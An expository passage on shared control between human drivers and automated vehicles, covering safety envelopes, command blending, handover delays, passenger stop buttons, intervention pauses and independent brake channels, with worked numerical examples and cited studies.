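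This arrangement would help the woman with the book if her button returned the steering to her but left the safety envelopes on. Pressing it when the car was halfway round the van would not cancel the swerve, because going straight would take the car outside the safe region. She could then steer wherever there was room.

Late intervention leaves the driver in charge for longer but makes the eventual correction more violent. Balachandran and colleagues therefore added a warning through the steering wheel, a torque proportional to the difference between the driver's steering and the steering the controller expects to need several steps later. They tested it at 7 m/s in a steer-by-wire car called X1, with obstacles that popped up in the right-hand lane. The controller knew about each obstacle before it appeared, so the test did not depend on sensors detecting it. The driver felt the wheel pull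 about 3.5 seconds before a possible collision. The published data compare one run with the warning and one without for a single driver, who steered earlier and more smoothly with the warning. This shows that the system works in a real car, but not how people in general respond to it.

*Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Brown, Funke and colleagues, 2016) later applied the same two envelopes to a car that drives itself, so those limits could in principle stay on while the driving passes from machine to human. In *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Karino and colleagues, 2024), the driver can let the car slide as long as the controller could still prevent a spin.

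The controller that Balachandran and colleagues describe treats the car's speed as constant over each plan and changes only the steering, so something else has to brake if a lorry blocks the whole road. It also infers what the driver wants from the position of the steering wheel, which doesn't indicate where a rider wants to go if nobody is holding it.

### Blending two sets of commands

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) divides shared control into switching and blending. A blending system combines the human's and the machine's commands in real time. Blending is risky when the car could pass an obstacle on either side. If the machine steers to pass 2 m to the left and the driver steers to pass 2 m to the right, an equal blend sends the car into the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it.

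Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the machine's command more weight as the danger grows. The controller in *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) does this. In a test with a real vehicle, it intervened quickly and strongly to avoid an obstacle detected 15 m away. The car steered more smoothly than in the comparison run and travelled 4.5 m further in six seconds. However, the driver's inputs in the comparison run came from a lookup table and matched those in the shared run, so the test doesn't show how well a person would have driven alone.

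People seem to like sharing control. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested it with eight drivers, who overtook in poor visibility and made evasive manoeuvres in a moving simulator. Safety and acceptance were better with the support than without it. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller that changes the user's commands as little as safety allows. Its 66 participants did better with the controller in a simulated environment, and reported a lighter workload, more trust and a greater sense of control. The greater sense of control is encouraging, because people might have felt that the corrections took control away. But the real-world test used a robot arm, which can usually stop without being hit from behind, as a car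 might be.

### Finishing the manoeuvre first

A car can also divide control over time. *Optimal Planning and Control for Hazard Avoidance of Front-Wheel Steered Ground Vehicles*, an MIT thesis, describes a full-sized car that normally leaves the driver in control and switches to an automatic controller when there is a hazard. A panic button could follow the same principle. If someone pressed it during an emergency manoeuvre, the car would finish the manoeuvre, check that she was ready and then give her control. International rules for motorway systems already permit such a delay.

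The best length for the delay depends on whether the emergency is real. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 35 m ahead. When the woman presses the button, the car brakes at 8 m/s² for T seconds. It then holds its speed for the one second it takes to hand her control, and she brakes just as hard. She stops with 8T − 10 metres to spare.

If the obstacle is a phantom, she drives on after the handover. A driver 20 m behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, misses her by 20 − 12T metres. A negative value in either case means a collision.

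| The car keeps control for | Real obstacle, 35 m ahead | Phantom, with another car 20 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits it at 12.6 m/s | No braking and no collision |
| 1 s | Hits it at 5.7 m/s | The car behind misses by 8 m |
| 1.5 s | Stops 2 m short | The car behind misses by 2 m |
| 2.5 s, until it has stopped | Stops 10 m short | The car behind hits it at a closing speed of 12 m/s |

Any delay between 1.25 and about 1.67 seconds prevents both collisions. Dividing control over time can therefore work better than giving either side authority throughout, even when the car can't tell whether the obstacle is real. But if she needs more than 1.5 seconds to take over, no delay prevents both collisions, and drivers in experiments took 2.7 seconds on average.

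A car that waits for the danger to pass, instead of waiting a fixed number of seconds, may never return control. In heavy traffic, one hazard may follow another, and a faulty sensor may keep detecting a hazard that isn't there. A maximum delay would prevent this, but in a long emergency it would give control to someone who still isn't ready.

### Choosing whether to stop, but not where

A button that requests a safe stop lets the passenger decide to stop and the car choose where. This division makes sense when each has information the other lacks. For example, a passenger knows she is about to faint, while the car may have a map that shows a lay-by round the next bend.

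Where the car stops still depends on the priorities its engineers have given it. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that a car might use the shoulder at speed, to keep traffic flowing, or only after it has stopped and has no other way forward. A request for a safe stop could lower the penalty for using the shoulder without changing the rules against collisions.

Even if the car doesn't search for a suitable place to stop, braking gently at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 10 seconds and 100 m. If the nearest lay-by is 600 m away, the passenger waits about 35 seconds, which is probably acceptable if she feels sick but could be far too long if she is choking.

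Engineers might limit the search to 30 seconds, after which the car would stop in its lane. In a 2 km tunnel, which takes 100 seconds to drive through at 20 m/s, that limit could leave the car inside with a fire on board. Without a limit, a passenger trying to escape from a violent companion might travel for miles. No fixed limit suits both passengers, so the car's response has to depend on why someone wants to stop, which a passenger can't indicate with a single button.

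The arrangement works worst when moving is itself the danger, as it was in the Cruise crash.

### Pausing the automation

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An emergency stop shuts the system down, and people hesitate to use it because restarting the system can be awkward. An intervention changes what the system does for a limited time or in a single case, while the automation stays active in the background and then resumes.

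His main example is automatic emergency braking in lorries. When a car joins a motorway close in front of a lorry, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off near slip roads and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would pause the system for a set time, after which it would switch itself back on and alert the driver. During a 30-second pause, a lorry moving at 25 m/s would travel 750 m without protection, but a driver who forgets the switch may have none for the rest of the day.

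Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require. A driver might pause automatic parking while a group of small children walks past, take over until the car has passed a construction site, or tell the car to go more slowly through attractive scenery. Each intervention corrects the car without rejecting everything it is doing.

Pausing works well for parking because the car is moving slowly. A car moving at 1 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 13 cm, so pausing stops it almost immediately. At 20 m/s, it needs 50 m. The woman with the book can't pause a swerve, because the car has to keep steering or braking until it has stopped.

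Automatic resumption can also surprise people. If the automation starts steering again while the driver is still turning the wheel, each may do something the other did not predict. Herrmann therefore wants the interface to show clearly when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control. He also allows designs in which a person can start an intervention but the system has final authority to end it if it might become dangerous.

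There is still little evidence for this approach. Herrmann worked out his categories from theory and says that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface to test. Laboratory experiments are difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. But companies could learn from everyday use, and he recommends recording interventions and the reasons for them. If lorry drivers keep pausing the brakes at the same slip road, for example, the software probably needs changing.

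### Settings the passenger chooses in advance

Passengers could also influence how a car drives before anything goes wrong. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, while an automated ambulance might leave more room around pedestrians. A company could let each passenger adjust some of these settings.

A passenger who dislikes hard braking might choose a limit of 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² for ordinary stops. A car travelling at 20 m/s would then start braking 100 m before a red light instead of 50 m. The car would still have to be able to exceed the limit in an emergency, when it may need to brake at 8 m/s².

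Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, connect human autonomy with self-determination, the good life and social deliberation. Self-determination is a good reason to let passengers choose their own route, speed and comfort. But a passenger who chooses smaller gaps also decides how much room a cyclist gets, so society as a whole should decide the limits of these settings. A reasonable rule is that passengers may make the car more cautious towards other people than the law requires, but never less.

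Even a cautious setting can cause trouble, for example by making a car go so slowly on a motorway that other drivers keep overtaking it. Passengers also can't use a setting to tell the car what they have just seen. The woman with the book may have chosen the gentlest driving available and still need to warn the car about the van.

### Who may press

Herrmann argues that organizations should specify who may start each kind of intervention, and under what conditions. In a car, the conditions should depend mainly on what the button does. Almost anyone can safely call for help, but only someone who is fit to drive should be able to take over the steering.

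A child may press any button within reach, so a car carrying only children needs to confirm most stop requests with an adult, perhaps by calling staff. It can't refuse every request, since a child may be the only person who knows that a seat belt is choking her sister. The car can start slowing while it waits for an answer, which limits the harm if nobody picks up.

A drunk passenger may have taken a robotaxi because she shouldn't drive. She should still be able to stop the car, since she may be right that she is sick or in danger, but the car should not let her take the wheel. Checking where she is looking won't protect anyone, because a drunk person can look straight at the road. The car would need to test separately for alcohol or give passengers no way to take over.

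Attackers are harder to exclude, because a button can't identify who pressed it. A passenger may need to stop the car to escape an attacker, but an attacker may also stop it to trap his victim on an empty road. Requiring a code from the passenger's phone would not help much, since the attacker could take the phone or force her to enter the code. In both cases, the victim is safer if the car stops in a busy, well-lit place, provided it can reach one soon.

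Police officers sometimes need to move a car as well as stop it. Sandy Times' *Would you trust a car with no steering wheel* describes an officer who eventually had to get into a driverless car, take control and move it himself. If the car had no steering wheel, an officer would need another way to move it, such as a portable controller or a remote driver. Any control on the outside of the car would have to check who was using it, since a harasser could otherwise use it to trap the people inside.

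### Who sets the limits

In all these designs, engineers have to choose the size of the buffer around a cyclist, the length of the delay and the test for whether a person is ready. The driver can act freely only within limits she didn't set.

The limits can also conflict. Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) found in simulations of aggressive manoeuvres that keeping a car stable sometimes conflicts with avoiding a collision. *A phase portrait approach to vehicle stabilization and envelope control* describes an earlier Stanford controller that stops the driver from steering beyond the largest stable angle as the car approaches its stability limit. This prevents a spin, but it could also stop a driver from swerving hard enough to miss a pedestrian. Funke (2015), in *Collision avoidance up to the handling limits for autonomous vehicles*, describes a controller that can prioritize avoiding a collision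 over keeping the car stable. Either priority may be sensible, but a driver has no time to choose during a swerve, so an engineer has to choose for her.

The shared controller also has slack variables, so its designers decide what the car will sacrifice first when there is no safe region left.

Sensor errors are a more serious problem, because the driver's control depends on the car detecting its surroundings correctly. If the car detects a van that isn't there, the 4.6 m band in the earlier example shrinks to 1.1 m, and the driver can't steer into the empty space. If the car misses a cyclist, the safe region includes the space he occupies, and the controller will let the driver steer into him.

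The automation can also distort the limits that should contain it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) identifies a flaw in some shared-control designs, in which unsafe assistance shifts the safety envelope. The proposed solution ties the envelope to a baseline that doesn't depend on the assistance, and limits how far the aircraft or vehicle can depart from that baseline. This kept the envelope in place in simulations of an F-16 under four kinds of severely unsafe assistance. A car in traffic is a harder case because the baseline may rely on the same faulty sensors as the assistance.

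### A stop button with its own path to the brakes

An independent stop channel connects the button to the brakes without going through the driving software. It works even if that software has crashed or calculates with certainty that the passenger is wrong. Carey's and Edwards's arguments both support this design.

A car has to keep steering while it stops. Suppose a car is rounding a bend with a radius of 200 m at 20 m/s, and the channel brakes it at 4 m/s². The car needs 50 m to stop. If the front wheels straighten, it ends up about 50²/(2 × 200), or 6 m, outside its path, which could put it in oncoming traffic or a ditch. Holding the wheels at their current angle works on a steady bend, but during a swerve it would carry the car off the road. The channel therefore needs at least a basic ability to follow the lane, but each added ability makes it harder to verify and to keep separate from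 the software it is meant to replace.

It also causes unnecessary stops. A hypothetical fleet of 8,000 robotaxis, each giving 20 rides a day, gives 160,000 rides a day. If someone presses the button by mistake on one ride in 10,000, 16 cars a day stop in traffic unnecessarily. If the driving software wrongly ignores a necessary stop on one ride in a million, the channel is needed about once every six days. That makes 100 false stops for every useful one, so the channel is worth having only if ignoring a necessary stop does more than 100 times as much harm as a false stop. That may well be true on a quiet street, where a false stop is mostly a nuisance, but it is much less likely on a fast road.

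Electrical faults can cause false stops too, and engineers can reduce these by using several channels. Suppose each channel fails to stop the car on one genuine request in 100, and signals a stop by mistake once in 1,000 journeys. If the faults are unrelated, the results are:

| Arrangement | Fails to stop on request | Stops because of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
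| Two channels, either of which can stop the car | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Two channels that must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three channels, any two of which can stop the car | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Three channels do better than one on both measures, although they cost more and lose much of their advantage if they share a battery or a connector. They don't help with mistaken presses, because all three receive the same signal when a frightened passenger presses the button.
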